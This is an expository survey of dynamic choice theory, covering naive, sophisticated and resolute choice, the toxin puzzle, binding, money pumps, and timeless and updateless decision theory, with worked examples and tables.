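Economists studied conflicts between plans and later choices long before anyone wrote about Omega. In 1956 Robert Strotz described a consumer who draws up the best spending plan for the coming years but later departs from it because her tastes have changed with time, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz distinguished two ways of choosing in this situation, and the philosopher Edward McClennen later developed a third.

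### Three ways through one tree

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* compares all three on a decision tree that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. A woman is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. She would most like to enjoy it for a while and then stop, but she would rather never start than become an addict. If she starts, she will become addicted and then prefer to continue.

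```
Before starting
├─ refuse → she never takes the drug
└─ start → she is now addicted, and chooses again
            ├─ stop:     pleasure without lasting harm
            └─ continue: serious damage to her health
```

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and doesn't ask whether she will carry it out. She starts, meaning to stop, and then continues. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and discards any plan she would abandon. She sees that if she starts she will continue, so she doesn't start. A resolute chooser starts, and then stops because that was her plan, even though by then she would rather continue.

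| Chooser | First choice | Second choice | Outcome by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Start | Continue | Worst |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | None | Second best |
| Resolute | Start | Stop | Best |

The sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, because she works out her second choice before she makes her first. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) treats "sophisticated choice" and "backward induction" as names for the same procedure.

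Milder changes of preference are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes, prefers to spend the money on one more treat. Few people seem to handle such problems by backward induction. In the experiment reported in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007), most subjects were naive or resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

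Keeping to a plan is easy to admire in the addict, because her later preference is a symptom of the drug, but it is harder to defend when a person's tastes stay the same. Suppose a woman has an 11% chance of reaching a node where she can take $1 million for certain or gamble on a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If she doesn't reach it, she gets nothing. Beforehand, she is choosing between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and she may well prefer the second. Yet if she reaches the node, she may prefer the certain million.

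Nobody who maximises expected utility could have both preferences, since the 11% chance of reaching the node scales both options down equally. But the combination is close to the pattern most people show in a problem by the economist Maurice Allais, which Howard Raiffa recast in two stages. At the node, naive and sophisticated choosers both take the certain million, though only the sophisticated chooser predicted this. A resolute chooser gambles as planned. McClennen developed his theory for agents like her.

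### Dispositions that pay

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended a kind of resolve in dealings between people. He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who always do what benefits them most, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return.

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of constrained and straightforward maximisers, who can partly read each other's dispositions. They meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 1. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, it fools the constrained one 20% of the time, getting 6 and leaving the other with 0, and otherwise both defect.

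| | Meets a constrained maximiser | Meets a straightforward maximiser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser | 4.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

In this population, constrained maximisers do better as long as they recognise each other more than 1.5 times as often as cheats fool them. Gauthier concluded that a rational person would adopt the constrained disposition, and that acting on it is rational too.

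The second step is the controversial one. Crossley, in *Toxic dispositions in strategic rational choice*, points out that such a disposition can justify acts that do not maximise utility when the agent performs them. If Bob has recognised Ann as a cooperator and is about to cooperate, she gets 6 by defecting and only 5 by cooperating. Bob already trusts her because of her disposition, and cooperating now would not increase that trust.

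Derek Parfit gave an example of a useful disposition that leads to irrational acts. A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was wise, but his actions under its influence are still irrational. Gauthier's defenders can answer that the drugged man has lost his judgement, whereas a constrained maximiser understands what she is doing. The dispute is therefore clearest when the agent is thinking clearly and nobody else will suffer if she changes her mind.

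### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

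A million is well worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this tonight, and if you expect to change your mind, you don't now intend to drink. You can't give yourself a further incentive either, because the contract rules out promises to other people, hypnosis, hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink, and similar tricks.

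Kavka explains that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting, not commands people can give themselves at will. You therefore can't form an intention when you see that you will have no reason to act on it. The money is a reason to intend to drink, but it gives you no reason to actually drink. A naive chooser might win the money by never asking whether she will still want to drink tomorrow, but a sophisticated chooser will ask and so won't win it.

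Gauthier held that it is rational to drink. He compared what you get by carrying out the plan with what you would have had if you had never adopted it. Drinking leaves you with a million dollars and a day's illness. Without the plan you would have had neither, which is worse. So it is rational both to adopt the plan and to carry it out.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on planning, replied that this is the wrong comparison to make in the afternoon, because never having adopted the plan is no longer an option. Your alternative to drinking is then to keep the million and stay well, which you prefer. Gustafsson agrees with Bratman, and Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also denies that the rationality of an intention carries over to the act.

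Bratman thinks people should sometimes resist a change of preference. Someone who has decided to stop at one glass of wine may want a second when it arrives, but if she drinks it, she will regret it in the morning. Both her earlier and her later judgement support her plan. The toxin case is different, because someone who planned to drink the toxin and then didn't would not regret it the next day.

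Gauthier's test also supports paying in some cases where someone predicts the agent's choice, but not in others. Parfit's hitchhiker passes the test if she pays, because she is better off alive and $1,000 poorer than she would have been if she were known to refuse. Someone who has seen Omega's coin land tails does not pass by paying, because she would lose $100 and would have lost nothing if she had never been disposed to pay. The test therefore justifies keeping to a plan only when the agent has actually benefited from being disposed to do so, and a defence of paying Omega needs a stronger principle.

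### Binding oneself

Perhaps an agent can avoid the problem by binding herself, that is, by irrevocably fixing her future course of action so that she has no later choice. Schwarz describes this as turning her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case in which a perfectly rational agent needs the ability to bind herself to a plan. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has made every choice within an hour. Eve likes apple, but she will lose her place in Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking one more piece cannot turn a finite total into an infinite one. So if her choice about any one piece has no influence on her later choices, she does better to take that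 piece, whatever she does about the rest. If she reasons this way about every piece, she takes them all and loses her place in Eden.

There is no last piece, so backward induction cannot begin here. Separability alone causes the disaster, since Eve judges each piece only by what can still follow from taking it. Arntzenius and colleagues think it would not help her to resolve at the start to take a million pieces and then stop, because after the millionth she would still do better to take one more. She would be safe if she could bind herself to stop. They conclude that agents like Eve suffer because they can't bind themselves, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality. In their view, people face only one decision at a time, so someone who makes each decision rationally is beyond criticism.

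Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that this defence concerns a different decision problem, since an agent who can bind herself has extra options. Doing well there doesn't excuse a theory under which she does badly in the problem she actually faces. It would if no decision rule could help an agent who can't bind herself, but Meacham's rule does: choose whatever you would have bound yourself to choose.

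To apply it, the agent scores every policy S by her initial probabilities P₀ and initial utilities u₀, adding up over all the ways w the world might be:

value of S = Σ P₀(w, supposing S) × u₀(w)

She then does what the best policy prescribes in her situation. Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory. It has causal and evidential versions, depending on how one reads "supposing". Eve has no best policy, because she could always take one more piece, but the theory allows her to stop after some large number of pieces. The hitchhiker pays, provided her initial view of the case matches the ex ante calculation.

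Unlike resolute choice, the theory doesn't require an agent to have willpower or to have made a plan. It therefore applies to counterfactual mugging, where she has no earlier resolution to keep but can still ask what she would have bound herself to do. But under the causal version, she still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor filled them before she was born, because no policy of hers could have influenced the prediction.

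Many people have asked Meacham why anyone should act on her initial probabilities when she now knows more. He answers that she does use what she has learned, because the policy prescribes different acts for different states of knowledge. The complaint that her act isn't reasonable by her current probabilities assumes the standard theory, which he disputes. The case for his own theory is that its verdicts seem right, but that will not persuade someone who finds it obvious that one should keep the $100 after tails. There is also some doubt about which probabilities count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first ones a person ever had, and prefers those she ought to have with no evidence at all. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory is a closely related answer that grew out of different problems.

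### Changing what one wants

A sophisticated chooser could also keep to her plan if her preferences changed to fit it. Spohn argues in *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that rationality sometimes requires such a change.

Spohn begins with a dinner party in the country. If he drives there, he will be drunk by the end of the evening and will think it safe to drive home and silly to pay for a taxi. While sober, he can predict this choice, but he shouldn't adopt the judgement behind it, so he should take a taxi there. Usually one ought to defer to one's later judgement because it will rest on more information, but in this case drink will have impaired it. Probabilities and utilities alone don't show whether a person's judgement has improved or worsened, so Spohn adds a ranking of possible states of mind as superior or inferior. An agent should predict her later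 choices from the state she will be in, but evaluate them from the relevant superior state.

He then applies this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in round 1 Ann thinks it 90% likely that she and Bob will make the same choice in round 7. She therefore values cooperating in round 7 at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. When round 7 arrives, though, she will follow CDT and treat Bob's choice as independent of her own, so defecting will look better by 1, whatever she thinks he will do.

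Spohn calls this a trap and regards the state of mind in round 7 as inferior. A rational player who sees the trap should change her utilities so that in round 7 cooperating really is worth 4.5 to her and defecting 1.5. If both players do this, they cooperate, so their belief that their choices will match is correct, and cooperation in the early rounds strengthens it. Spohn would treat the toxin the same way. You see that your reluctance would cost you a million, so you come to value drinking, and tomorrow you drink without second thoughts.

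Spohn admits that the solution may seem "cheap or miraculous", and it faces two difficulties. The first is circularity. Ann has reason to change her utilities only if she already expects her choices to match Bob's, and she has reason to expect that only if both of them will change their utilities. Players who began without this expectation would keep defecting, and their pessimism would be just as well supported. Spohn says that rational players should begin with the optimistic belief, but does not show that they must.

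The other difficulty is that the new utilities seem to replace the prisoner's dilemma with a different game. Spohn himself objects that outside authorities who punish defectors do this. He replies that here the change comes from the players' own insight. But he also accepts that, at least for now, defecting is rational in a dilemma played only once. Round 10 is such a dilemma when it arrives, differing only in that the players had time to think about it beforehand.

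### Paying for what you already have

Resolve also affects which preferences count as irrational. In a money pump, an agent accepts a series of trades, each of which she prefers to make, and ends up paying for something she could have kept for free.

Gustafsson retells the earliest example, from 1955. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A). She would also consider an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But she prefers C to A, because that difference in pay is too large to ignore. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging her $20 each time. She ends up with A again and is $60 poorer. The example is meant to show that circular preferences are irrational.

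This pump works only on people who don't look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backward. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with A at a cost of $60. She prefers to keep C, so she stops after the first trade.

Backward induction doesn't always protect her, however. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz constructed a pump in which the exploiter repeats his offers when she refuses, and an agent who reasons backward still pays. That pump relied on her continuing to trust her own rationality after an irrational move, which is the assumption that caused so much trouble in the centipede. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore used a tree in which accepting any offer ends the matter, just as stopping does in the centipede. In the academic's case it looks like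 this:

```
Offer 1
├─ accept → A, minus $20
└─ refuse → Offer 2
             ├─ accept → B
             └─ refuse → Offer 3
                          ├─ accept → C
                          └─ refuse → A
```

At the third offer she would accept C, which she prefers to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept it and get B. Refusing the first offer would leave her with B, and she would rather pay $20 for A. So she accepts the first offer and pays $20 for the job she already had. By adding more offers, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can raise the cost to over a million dollars.

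A resolute academic refuses all three offers and keeps A without paying anything. If that is rational, the money pump doesn't show that her preferences are irrational, because the loss comes from choosing afresh at each node. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) argued similarly that people who violate standard axioms of expected utility theory need not choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another, although those who never look ahead can typically be led into one.

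### What the plan counts for later

Gustafsson replies by asking what goes on in the resolute academic's mind when she reaches the third offer. She prefers C to A, and she can choose C.

Perhaps making the plan left her unable to accept. Then she has bound herself, which the tree did not include as an option, and people who make plans can usually still break them. Perhaps she adopted new preferences along with the plan and now wants A more than C. Then the money-pump argument has succeeded, because she had to give up her circular preferences to escape the pump. Or perhaps she still prefers C and refuses it anyway. Since the payoffs already include everything she cares about, she is then choosing what she doesn't want, all things considered.

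She might instead care about keeping to her plan for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, because her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply and having once adopted it is not itself a reason to keep to it. The economist Mark Machina had offered a case in which the past does seem to matter. A mother with one treat and two children tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Before the toss she didn't mind which child won, but after heads she wants Abigail to have it, and she would not toss again. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Benjamin the treat after he has lost the toss is a different outcome from giving it to him after he has won. Once the payoffs reflect this, she can ignore the branches she can no longer reach.

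Only some of this counts against the hitchhiker. Her preferences aren't circular, and she can reasonably want both to stay alive and to keep $1,000, so her trouble doesn't expose a fault in what she wants. But the question about the moment of choice applies equally to her.

McClennen later tried to answer it by requiring that a plan be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she acts on it. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the defence is that planning lets a person coordinate with her later self and so saves resources that she values at both times. Suppose the hitchhiker could have reassured the motorist by signing an enforceable contract at a cost of $200. If her resolve alone reassures him, she saves the $200 and is equally glad of it in the desert and in the city. But once she is in the city, she has already saved that money, and she can save another $1,000 by not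 paying him. She can explain why she is glad to be a resolute person, but she still needs a reason to pay now that she is safe.

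## How does timeless decision theory choose?

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay that doesn't depend on any promise or resolution. She reaches her choice in the city by a process of reasoning, and the motorist's forecast in the desert depended on what that process would produce. Under TDT, she should choose as if she were determining the result of that process and everything that depends on it, including the forecast. Yudkowsky (2009) explains the idea with two calculators in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

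### Uncertainty about a sum

Suppose you inspect every transistor in two calculators on Earth. Both are set to work out 123 × 456, which you haven't worked out yourself. One then goes to Mars and the other to Venus. If you hear that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too, before any signal could have travelled between them.

This conflicts with a standard rule about causes. If neither of two events causes the other, and you know all their common causes and nothing about their common effects, then you should learn nothing about one by observing the other. For example, if two sealed envelopes contain copies of the same letter, you can learn what is in one by opening the other, unless you already read the letter before it was copied. With the calculators, you have seen every physical cause they share, but you can still learn about one display by looking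 at the other.

Yudkowsky keeps the rule by adding the result of 123 × 456 to the causal diagram as a node, with arrows to both displays. (A node in a causal diagram is a fact that may vary, not a point of choice as in a game tree.) Because you don't know the result, it behaves like an unobserved common cause.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) shows what goes wrong without this node. Suppose the calculators are working out 678 × 987, and you know only that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168. You give each answer a probability of ½ on each display. If you treated the displays as independent, you would see a ¼ chance that the first shows 669,186 and the second 669,168, and you would value a ticket paying $100 in that case at $25. But you wouldn't actually pay ten cents for the ticket, because you expect both calculators to show the same answer. For Yudkowsky, the node represents a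 person's uncertainty about a result, which follows the same rules as uncertainty about a physical cause, and doesn't imply that numbers physically act on calculators.

### The procedure

TDT applies this treatment to the agent's own decision. Her computation is her decision process applied to the particular problem she faces. She chooses as follows:

1. Draw a causal diagram that includes a node C for the output of her computation, with arrows to everything that runs or predicts it.
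2. Condition on what she knows, including the state in which her own reasoning starts.
3. For each possible act A, set C to A. Recalculate everything downstream of C, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Perform the act with the highest expected value.

In symbols, she picks the act A with the highest

TDT: T(A) = Σ P(C = A □→ O | K) × u(O)

Here O ranges over the possible outcomes, u(O) is the utility of O, and K is what she knows about the rest of the world. The arrow □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". P(C = A □→ O | K) is therefore the probability, given K, that O would result if her computation returned A.

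The standard way to calculate the effects of an intervention in a causal graph is to set a node by hand and cut the arrows that lead into it, which Yudkowsky calls surgery. CDT can be understood as performing surgery on the physical act, while TDT performs it on the output of the computation. The choice of node matters only if something besides the act depends on the computation.

An example from Gary Drescher shows why some form of surgery is necessary. An agent can choose any whole number from 1 to 7 and receives that amount. She has worked out that choosing 7 would get her 7, and now considers 6. "I always choose what is best," she reasons, "so if I chose 6, it would have to be worth at least 7." The inference is valid, but it makes the options impossible to compare. TDT cuts the arrows into C, which stops her from drawing conclusions about why she would have chosen 6.

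### Newcomb's problem and a matching problem with sodas

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem copies an agent at 7 a.m., runs an exact simulation of the agent's choice, and uses the result to decide whether to fill the opaque box. The agent then chooses at 8 a.m.

```
Output of the agent's computation
├─ the simulation's choice at 7 → contents of the opaque box
└─ the agent's choice at 8      → boxes taken
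```

If the output is "one box", the simulation takes one box and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it is "both boxes", the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. A follower of TDT therefore takes one box. The agent's act at 8 and the contents of the opaque box depend on the same output, but the act still has no effect on the past.

Under CDT, the agent changes only the act at 8 and holds the simulation's choice fixed. Yudkowsky objects that this requires imagining the same computation giving two different answers, as if two working calculators disagreed about 678 × 987. He also argues that it can lead to bad bets. Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of 100 past games, and an agent who follows CDT takes 63% as the chance that it is full now. She can add a side bet to taking both boxes, paying $100 to receive $500 if the opaque box is full. She calculates an average gain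 of $215, but she will almost certainly lose the $100, because the predictor expected her to take both boxes. She can avoid the mistake if she knows in advance that she will take both and infers that the opaque box is empty.

Most predictors would not simulate the agent exactly. To model them, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. TDT then gives the same expected values as EDT, so it favours taking one box unless the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. He admits that this treatment is "somewhat ad-hoc".

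The two theories disagree about a problem that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give each volunteer one of two sodas at random, without saying which. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Each volunteer then chooses chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank the soda that creates the desire for chocolate will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

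At the moment of choice, a follower of EDT values chocolate at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000. But before drinking the soda, she would rather commit to vanilla. A commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get, so vanilla is worth 501,000 and chocolate 500,000. A follower of TDT prefers vanilla at both times, because the output of her decision computation does not affect which soda she gets.

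| Theory | Newcomb: would bind herself to | Newcomb: chooses | Soda: would bind herself to | Soda: chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box | Both boxes | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| EDT | One box | One box | Vanilla | Chocolate |
| TDT | One box | One box | Vanilla | Vanilla |

CDT and EDT each have a problem in which an agent would pay to prevent herself from making the later choice. TDT avoids this conflict in both problems. The soda case doesn't fit the theory neatly, however, because step 2 assumes that the agent knows the state in which her reasoning starts, whereas the soda affects her through a desire she can't detect. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky accepts that an agent who can't observe her own preferences falls outside the theory as he had formulated it.

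### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Suppose Ann plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of herself. The two sit in identical rooms and cannot communicate. As before, each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

Under CDT, Ann treats her copy's choice as fixed. She gains 1 by defecting whatever the copy chooses, so both defect and get 1. Under TDT, a single output determines both choices. She gets 5 if that output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so she cooperates. She doesn't need to feel affection for her copy or trust a promise. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality.

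A follower of TDT does not cooperate with everyone. Against a machine that always cooperates, Ann defects and takes 6, because nothing she computes affects the machine. Intermediate cases depend on how likely it is that the other player runs the same computation. Call this probability s, and suppose that otherwise the other player cooperates with some fixed probability c. Then

- cooperating is worth 5s + 5c(1 − s);
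- defecting is worth s + (1 + 5c)(1 − s).

The difference is 5s − 1, so Ann cooperates if s is above 1/5, whatever c is.

The symmetry between copies also hides a difficulty, which Yudkowsky describes in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009). Ann wants to cooperate only if Bob's cooperation depends on hers, not merely because she predicts that he will cooperate. Bob wants the same of her, so each choice depends on how the other depends on it, and so on without end. Copies can avoid this regress because they know they will reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky had no general method for players in different positions, and said that his theory worked only when the other players' choices could be treated as functions of the agent's own.

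### Why TDT pays the motorist but not Omega

Once the hitchhiker has reached the city, she knows that the motorist rescued her, and under CDT and EDT she treats the rescue as settled. Under TDT she recalculates it, because the motorist's forecast depends on the output of her computation. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes her as reasoning that if she had decided not to pay, the motorist would have left her in the desert. Paying and not paying therefore have the same values for her as they did before the motorist made the forecast, so paying still looks far better after the danger has passed. The same reasoning leads a TDT agent to take only one box when she can see that both are full.

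TDT therefore rejects separability, since an outcome that can no longer happen can still affect the choice. This happens only when the agent's own computation could have led to that outcome. In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss does not depend on anything the agent computes, so after tails she conditions on tails. Paying Omega would then only cost her money, so she refuses, although paying was the better policy before the toss.

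Yudkowsky did not defend this result. In *Problems I Can't Solve*, he argues that paying is the right answer because an agent who expected many such offers would change herself into one who pays. "But I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'," he writes. A follower of TDT who foresaw Omega's offer would want to commit to paying before the toss, just as a follower of CDT would want to commit to taking one box before Newcomb's problem. TDT removes the conflict between plan and choice when the conflict comes from a prediction of what the agent does, but not when it comes from updating on an event she could not have influenced.

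### What if a computation had given a different answer?

All these results require the agent to work out what would follow if her computation returned something else. But a fixed computation has only one possible output, so supposing that it gives another is like supposing that 678 × 987 is 669,168 rather than 669,186. It is unclear whether 679 × 987 would then be different too, or whether the rules of multiplication would have to change. Ordinary logic can't settle this, because anything follows from a contradiction.

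Yudkowsky concedes that a follower of TDT imagines impossible worlds whenever she considers an option she won't take. He defends this on the grounds that she doesn't yet know which worlds are impossible, whereas a follower of CDT imagines her copy answering differently from her, which she can see at once is impossible. That may justify imagining such worlds, but it doesn't tell the follower of TDT what they contain. In the standard problems, the story makes clear which arrows to draw. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges that TDT is incomplete when computations are similar but not identical, or when one computation reasons about another in the abstract.

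Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, say that making choices requires a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning, and that one "does not yet exist". They examined two ways to formalise it, one using causal diagrams and the other searching for proofs about what each output would lead to. Under the second method, an agent can prove absurd things about options she will not take, because a false statement implies everything. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences from absurd ones. A statement with a short proof would count as a real consequence if its opposite had no similarly short proof.

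*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues that this fails. In its example, essentially, an agent can take $5 or open a door. Behind the door is $10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and nothing if they aren't. The agent opens the door only if those axioms prove that doing so would yield $10. Since the axioms are presumably consistent, opening the door would yield $10. Yet there is a short proof that it would yield nothing. If the agent opened the door, the axioms would prove that it did so and that it got $10, and therefore that they are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that these axioms can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent, so there would be no money behind the door.

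Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises the same problem for TDT's successor, FDT, which has no stated method for calculating probabilities under an impossible supposition. He suggests that an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A. This avoids the contradiction, since she could have been a different kind of agent without any change in mathematics.

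Yudkowsky answers that every decision theory relies on claims about acts the agent doesn't perform, and that CDT's are usually taken for granted. A follower of TDT, he adds, can test hers. If she takes both boxes once out of curiosity, she will find only the $1,000 her theory predicted. A defender of CDT would reply that this is the wrong test. To find out what the act itself causes, an outside force that the predictor hadn't foreseen should make the choice, and then taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more than taking one. The two sides disagree about which experiment matters, and no experimental result could settle that disagreement.

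### Can evidence replace surgery?

SMK, a contributor to LessWrong, argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that agents should use ordinary conditional probabilities about the output of their computation. They would ask what their output is evidence of, instead of what would follow if they set it. SMK mainly criticizes FDT and updateless decision theory, but the argument also covers TDT.

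Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory. They take shortcuts, and two agents are unlikely to take exactly the same ones. Suppose Ann and Bob each follow the ideal theory's recommendation 90% of the time and make their errors independently. Neither knows what the theory recommends in their prisoner's dilemma, and both think it equally likely to recommend cooperation or defection. Because they run different computations, setting the output of Ann's doesn't change the output of Bob's. Bob cooperates with probability ½ whatever she does, so her expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 3.5 from defecting. Ann therefore defects, and Bob defects by the same reasoning.

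Conditional probabilities give the opposite result. If Ann cooperates, the ideal theory probably recommends cooperation, which makes it 82% likely that Bob cooperates too. If she defects, the probability that Bob cooperates is 18%. Cooperating is then worth 5 × 0.82 = 4.1, and defecting is worth 1 + 5 × 0.18 = 1.9.

SMK considers several ways to rescue the surgical version:

- Ann and Bob might happen to use the same approximation. With these payoffs, the probability of that would have to exceed 1/5, and SMK thinks it would be far lower because there are so many ways to approximate a theory.
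- They might both apply the ideal theory exactly to easy problems and approximate it only for hard ones. SMK grants that this is fairly realistic but considers it fragile.
- They might settle on an obvious standard method of approximation. It would have to be implausibly precise, and an agent with more computing power would have to leave some of it unused.

A reader replied under the post that SMK takes the diagrams too literally. In the reader's view, people add nodes for computations because this usefully models what happens when they decide, and the history of the software doesn't determine where the nodes must go. Ann could then draw one node for what she and Bob have in common. This would restore cooperation, but she would need a principle for deciding how much similarity is enough, and Yudkowsky's theory had left that question open.

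Conditional probabilities have a drawback too. They can lead to the mistake that EDT makes with the sodas, which is to favor a choice that is evidence of a good outcome but does nothing to bring it about. SMK argues that this problem disappears if an agent can observe her own inclinations, because she then learns nothing more from her act. If she can't observe them and they determine what she does, SMK questions whether she is really making a choice. This answer doesn't fully cover the soda drinkers, because their hidden desires influence their choices but fail to determine them in one case out of ten.

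## How does updateless decision theory choose, and why does it not update?

Under TDT, an agent who has seen tails refuses to pay Omega because she conditions on tails before she compares her options. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) leaves out the conditioning. Dai published it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), six days before Yudkowsky's post about the two calculators, as an attempt to combine ideas that LessWrong members had been discussing.

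### One answer, many worlds

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, has access to its own source code. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and everything its sensors have recorded, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the universe as a program that calls S at certain points, much as a payroll program calls a routine for working out tax. The agent doesn't know which program describes the actual universe, so it has a list of candidates. In the simplest case, it also has a probability for each candidate and a utility for each way that a candidate might run. It then chooses as follows:

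1. Take one possible output Y, and suppose that S returns Y whenever it receives X.
2. Work out how each candidate program would run on that supposition.
3. Weight the utility of each run by the original probability of the program, and add up the results.
4. Do the same for every other possible output, and return the one with the highest total.

The output of S can affect a program that calls S, or one that contains a different routine that always gives the same answer as S, such as a predictor's model of the agent. Dai calls effects of the second kind logical consequences. UDT uses them in place of TDT's node for the agent's computation, so it needs no causal diagram. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate them. How such a subroutine would work is an open problem, so UDT shares TDT's difficulty with supposing that a fixed computation gives a different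 answer.

The input X identifies the question the agent is answering, but it doesn't change the probability of any world. When Omega asks for $100 after tails, the world in which the coin landed heads still has a probability of ½, and Omega's model of the agent gives the same answer there. Paying is still worth 4,950, so the agent pays. Dai notes that the agent can ignore worlds where nothing depends on what S returns on X, because they add the same amount to the total for every output. The agent never needs to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the others.

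### Predicting the next ball

Dai uses an urn with five red and five white balls to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. The balls are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability q that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, so a correct prediction made with certainty scores 0 and a prediction of 0.5 always scores −1.

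Suppose the first ball is red. An agent that updates sees that four of the nine remaining balls are red and answers 4/9. An updateless agent keeps every possible order of the balls at its original probability, and asks which answer to the input "one red ball so far" gives the best average score over all of them. In half the orders the first ball is white, so the question never comes up and the answer makes no difference. The probability that the first two balls are both red is 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, and the probability of red followed by white is 5/10 × 5/9 = 5/18. The answer q therefore contributes

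2/9 × log₂ q + 5/18 × log₂(1 − q)

to the average score. This is highest when q is 4/9, which is also the updating agent's answer. To update, one would divide both weights by ½, the probability that the first ball is red. Dividing both by the same number cannot change which q is best, so the agent loses nothing by skipping that step.

In Dai's sample run, the agent finishes with a score of −7.98. It would get the same score whatever order the colours came in, because its predictions give equal probability to each of the 252 possible orders. An agent that ignored the balls and always answered 0.5 would finish with −10. The updateless agent does respond to evidence, since it gives different answers to different inputs, but it judges all those answers by one fixed set of probabilities.

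### Updating when it pays

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a general condition under which an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated. The agent's choice on one branch must have a negligible effect on how likely each branch is and on the expected utility of the others. This is the condition under which plan and choice normally agree. In the urn example, the answer after a red ball does not affect what happens when the first ball is white.

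How much the agent should let evidence count can depend on how much a predictor lets it count. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Omega's game in which the agent may lose $10 or win $100. The coin is biased, and at first the agent considers every degree of bias equally likely. Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. There are two versions of what happens if that toss lands on the winning side:

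- Omega pays if the agent would have given up the $10 after seeing these same demonstration tosses. The agent should then use the demonstration to estimate the bias, and give up the $10 only if the losing side had a probability below 10/11. If ten demonstration tosses all landed on the losing side, that probability is 11/12, so she refuses.
- Omega pays with a probability equal to the overall chance that she would give up the $10, averaged over all the demonstrations she might have seen. She should then hand over the money whatever she saw. Before the demonstration, both sides are equally likely. Each demonstration after which she would pay therefore adds $50 to her expected winnings, multiplied by its probability, and costs at most $10 multiplied by the same probability.

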